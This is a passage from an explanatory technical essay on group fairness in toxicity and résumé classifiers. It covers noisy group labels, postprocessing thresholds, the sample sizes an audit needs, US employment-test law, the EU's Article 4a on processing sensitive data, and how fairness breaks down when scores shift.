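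Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2020), in *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data*, prove that this can happen to any classifier that uses a noisy group label to make decisions, and they identify postprocessing as especially vulnerable. A classifier that uses only the text is safer. If the label errors are random and its error rates are exactly equal across the noisy groups, they are also equal across the true groups. Any gap looks smaller than it is, as in the first row of the table, but an auditor who knows how often the labels are wrong can calculate the true gap. Here the noisy gap is 62% of the true gap, so a noisy gap of 23 implies a true gap of 23 divided by 0.62, or 37.

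The same arithmetic can produce a threshold, 2.13, at which the groups' real false-positive rates match, but only on average. The rate is 13% for dialect writers whom the program recognises and still 61% for those it overlooks.

Mozannar and colleagues study labels that people deliberately randomise for privacy, so the errors are random, whereas a dialect classifier's errors depend on the wording. It will tend to miss comments with few dialect features, and the toxicity classifier may well give those comments lower toxicity scores too. If so, the leftover gap would be smaller than in the table.

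### Using a probability instead of a guess

An operator can also use the second classifier's group probabilities directly, without reducing them to a single predicted group. In *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, Xian and Zhao add a penalty to each possible decision, weighted by these probabilities. For demographic parity, this gives a threshold that varies with the text, like Menon and Williamson's. Equalizing false-positive rates requires predicting group and label together, because only harmless comments count toward those rates.

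Let η be the probability that a comment is toxic, and q the probability that it comes from a dialect writer if it is harmless. Minimising errors under the constraint gives the rule "flag if"

η/(1 − η) > 1 + w₁q + w₀(1 − q),

where w₁ and w₀ are the penalties for flagging harmless comments by dialect writers and by others. A linear program finds the penalties, which must cancel out when weighted by each group's share of harmless comments. If dialect writers post 10% of them, w₁ = 1.8 and w₀ = −0.2 is one such pair. The threshold on η is then 0.74 for a comment that is certainly in dialect, 0.44 for one that certainly isn't, and 0.64 when q is one half.

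The group predictor can be wrong about individual comments and still keep the gap within the chosen tolerance, as long as it is multicalibrated. Here, that means it is right on average among comments with the same toxicity score and the same predicted probabilities. Errors in these averages can widen the gap, and more so for small groups. Under Xian and Zhao's bound, an average error of half a percentage point can widen the gap by up to 10 percentage points if the combination makes up 10% of the data.

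*Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (2024) objects that the method controls the gap only in the limit of large samples, so an operator with a few thousand comments has no firm guarantee. The computation also grows with the number of labels, and equalized odds for two genders and the 28 occupations in Bias-Bios takes more than 3,000 constraints. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025), which applies the method to closed language models, saves computation on that dataset by equalizing only recall, where most of the disparity is.

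Knowing the group is still better than predicting it. Xian and Zhao got fairer results in most cases when the predictors had the true group as an input. *Post-processing fairness with minimal changes* (Di Gennaro, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) lists 11 earlier postprocessing methods, seven of which need the group at the moment of decision. The paper's own method, which doesn't need it, trains a small network to rescale each score, and it changed fewer decisions than competing methods. On two tabular datasets with race as the group, it matched or beat the group-blind version of Xian and Zhao's method, but Xian and Zhao's version that used each person's recorded race did better than both.

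### How many labelled texts an audit needs

Even with perfect knowledge of the group, someone has to measure its error rates. Woodworth and colleagues analyse a simple test that measures the gaps in recall and false-positive rate on a sample and raises an alarm if the larger one exceeds α/2. With probability at least 1 − δ, the test tells a classifier with no gap from one with a gap of α or more, provided the sample size n satisfies

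n > 16·log(32/δ) / (α²·P),

where P is the share of the rarest combination of group and label. For a gap of 10 points and a 5% risk of error, n·P must exceed about 10,300, so the rarest combination needs that many examples. Halving the gap to detect quadruples the number.

In Surana's test set of 20,000 comments, only about 93 are toxic comments about white people. At that rate, the bound requires 2.2 million labelled comments. The bound is a worst-case guarantee, and the usual margin-of-error calculation requires far fewer. With 93 comments, a recall near 50% is uncertain by about 10 points in either direction. Reducing that to 5 points requires about 385 such comments, which means a random sample of about 83,000.

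An operator can avoid most of this labelling by searching for comments that mention the group. About a third of the comments about white people in Surana's data are toxic, so labelling about 1,100 of them would yield enough toxic examples. Searching is less reliable when group membership is inferred, because a search by dialect finds only the writers whose dialect the program detects.

Random errors in the group labels also increase the amount of data needed. In Mozannar and colleagues' bound for two groups, the required sample grows with the fourth power of π/(2π − 1), where π is the share of correct labels. Under this bound, labels that are 80% correct require about three times as much data as perfect labels, and labels that are 60% correct require 81 times as much.

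Woodworth and colleagues reject measuring harm as a share of all texts, because a combination that makes up 0.5% of the data could then have any error rate without exceeding a tolerance of 5%. Measuring the rate within each combination instead gives the operator a reason to collect more data on small groups.

### Employment tests in the United States

In the United States, Section 106 of the *Civil Rights Act of 1991* bans the discriminatory use of test scores in hiring and promotion. An employer who is selecting or referring candidates for a job or promotion may not adjust the scores of "employment related tests", "use different cutoff scores" for them or otherwise alter their results on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin (U.S. Code, 2011).

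A National Academies report on a job-referral test describes a practice of the kind the ban covers. The test's administrators did group-specific recalibration with a conversion table, which turned each raw score into a percentile within the applicant's own racial group. For one family of jobs, a black applicant with a raw score of 283 and a white applicant with 327 both received a score of 70 and the same referral priority.

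The provision doesn't specify whether a program that scores résumés counts as an employment-related test. If it does, the ban covers separate thresholds or calibration curves for different groups, even when they improve accuracy. Predicting race from the résumé instead of asking for it would be a weak defence, since the adjustment would still depend on race. The provision applies only to employment, so it doesn't stop a website from using a different threshold for comments that mention gay people.

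### Sensitive data in the European Union

European rules address this through data protection. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July 2026, replaced the AI Act's older provision on the subject with a new Article 4a. It allows providers of high-risk AI systems to "exceptionally" process special categories of personal data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. According to the notes in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, these categories include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. They do not include sex or first language, which other rules govern.

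The conditions are strict. The provider must show that synthetic, anonymised or other data would not be enough, must restrict access to the data it uses, and may not pass that data to others. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

The old rule covered only providers of high-risk systems. The new one also covers organisations that use those systems, and providers and users of other AI where bias is likely to endanger health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. A moderation service could therefore qualify, though the article doesn't oblige anyone to look for bias in these additional cases. EPR's *European Parliament adopts AI Act Simplification Position* reports that the European Disability Forum objects to the expansion because it allows companies to process sensitive data without individual consent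 in many more cases.

The deletion rule suits methods that use group data once, such as reweighting, a refit or an audit, but group-specific thresholds need each person's group for every decision. Article 4a doesn't specify whether each such use counts as correcting bias, so a company that kept asking applicants for their ethnicity to choose a threshold would be relying on a broad interpretation of it. Even if the company may process the data, discrimination law may still prohibit using different thresholds for different groups.

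### Does training avoid unequal treatment?

These limits make training-time methods attractive, because the finished classifier does not take group membership as an input. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, doubt that this makes the methods fairer. They use "treatment disparity" for rules that treat groups differently and "impact disparity" for unequal outcomes, and they distinguish these terms from the legal concepts of disparate treatment and disparate impact.

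If the other features reveal the group completely, a flexible classifier can infer it and apply any group-specific rule without having the group as an input. Lipton and colleagues think such a classifier deserves as much legal suspicion as one that uses the group openly. If the features reveal the group only in part, the classifier gives people better results for resembling the group.

In a simulation of 2,000 job candidates, men averaged 11 years of experience and women 5. Past employers had looked only at experience. A training method equalised hiring rates by favouring long hair, which was irrelevant to the job but more common among women. It rejected several women with more than 12 years of experience because their hair was short, and hired less experienced men with long hair.

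A test on about 9,000 real applications to a master's program showed the same thing on a smaller scale. Lipton and colleagues changed a quarter of the women's positive labels to negative to simulate past discrimination. Gender was hard to predict from the other data, with an AUC of 0.59. The training method still shifted decisions towards applicants whose other data resembled women's, and 5 of the 43 people it newly rejected were women. It raised women's admission rate from 71.4% of men's to 77.6%, the highest it could reach. Separate thresholds reached 78.3% at the same accuracy, and roughly 100% with a loss of less than one percentage point of accuracy.

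This is expected, because separate thresholds on the true probabilities are the most accurate way to meet such a requirement. Unlike the hair-length rule, they also keep the better-qualified candidate ahead within each group.

In text, the equivalent of hair length might be a spelling. A head trained to equalise false alarms between dialects may simply lower the score of every tweet that contains "finna", which helps anyone who uses the word but not Black authors who don't. Thresholds based on a predicted group have the same defect, and the dialect writers with a 61% false-positive rate are an example.

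The argument is weaker when the original score is poor, because training may then teach the classifier to use a better feature, which narrows the gap without favouring anyone for resembling a group. Lipton and colleagues tested only one training method, on data with no text. They also acknowledge that designing a fair test in advance fits the Supreme Court's decision in *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a case about a promotion exam for firefighters, better than changing the results afterwards. An employer's lawyers may therefore prefer training-time methods even where thresholds would treat individuals more sensibly. Before choosing such a method, the employer should check whose outcomes changed and whether anything relevant to the job explains the changes.

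### When the scores move

Thresholds that are fair when fitted can become unfair, depending on what changes. If abuse becomes more common but the kinds of abusive and harmless comments stay the same, the error rates remain equal across groups.

A change in the harmless comments themselves does more damage. Suppose a news event raises the scores of harmless comments that mention an identity by half a standard deviation. With the thresholds from the level-shift example, the false-positive rate for these comments rises from 24% to 41%, while the rate for other comments stays at 24%. A sample of 100 newly labelled harmless comments from the group would reveal an increase that large, but could easily miss one of 5 percentage points.

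Most of the studies of group thresholds described so far fitted and tested them on data from the same source, so they provide little evidence of how long such thresholds keep working. In the résumé experiments, a longer prompt was enough to widen the racial gap, so thresholds fitted with one prompt may not work with another. With detectors of AI-written text, the group of writers affected by the gap also changes with conditions.

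Operators can also break parity by moving a threshold later, for instance to flag fewer comments during a busy week. Xian and Zhao warn that their method doesn't preserve fairness after such a change, and the same can happen with ordinary group thresholds. Suppose scores for harmless comments are normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 outside the group, and a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.5 inside it. Thresholds of 0.718 outside the group and 2.077 inside it both give a false-positive rate of 24%. Raising both thresholds by 1 lowers the rate to 4% outside the group but only to 8% inside it. To keep the rates equal, the operator has to refit the pair for each new level of strictness.

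A representation with class-conditional invariance would avoid this, because every threshold would produce equal error rates across groups. Xian and Zhao regard this as an advantage of fair representation learning over their method. It remains an open problem whether postprocessing alone can produce scores that are both fair and as accurate as possible at every threshold.
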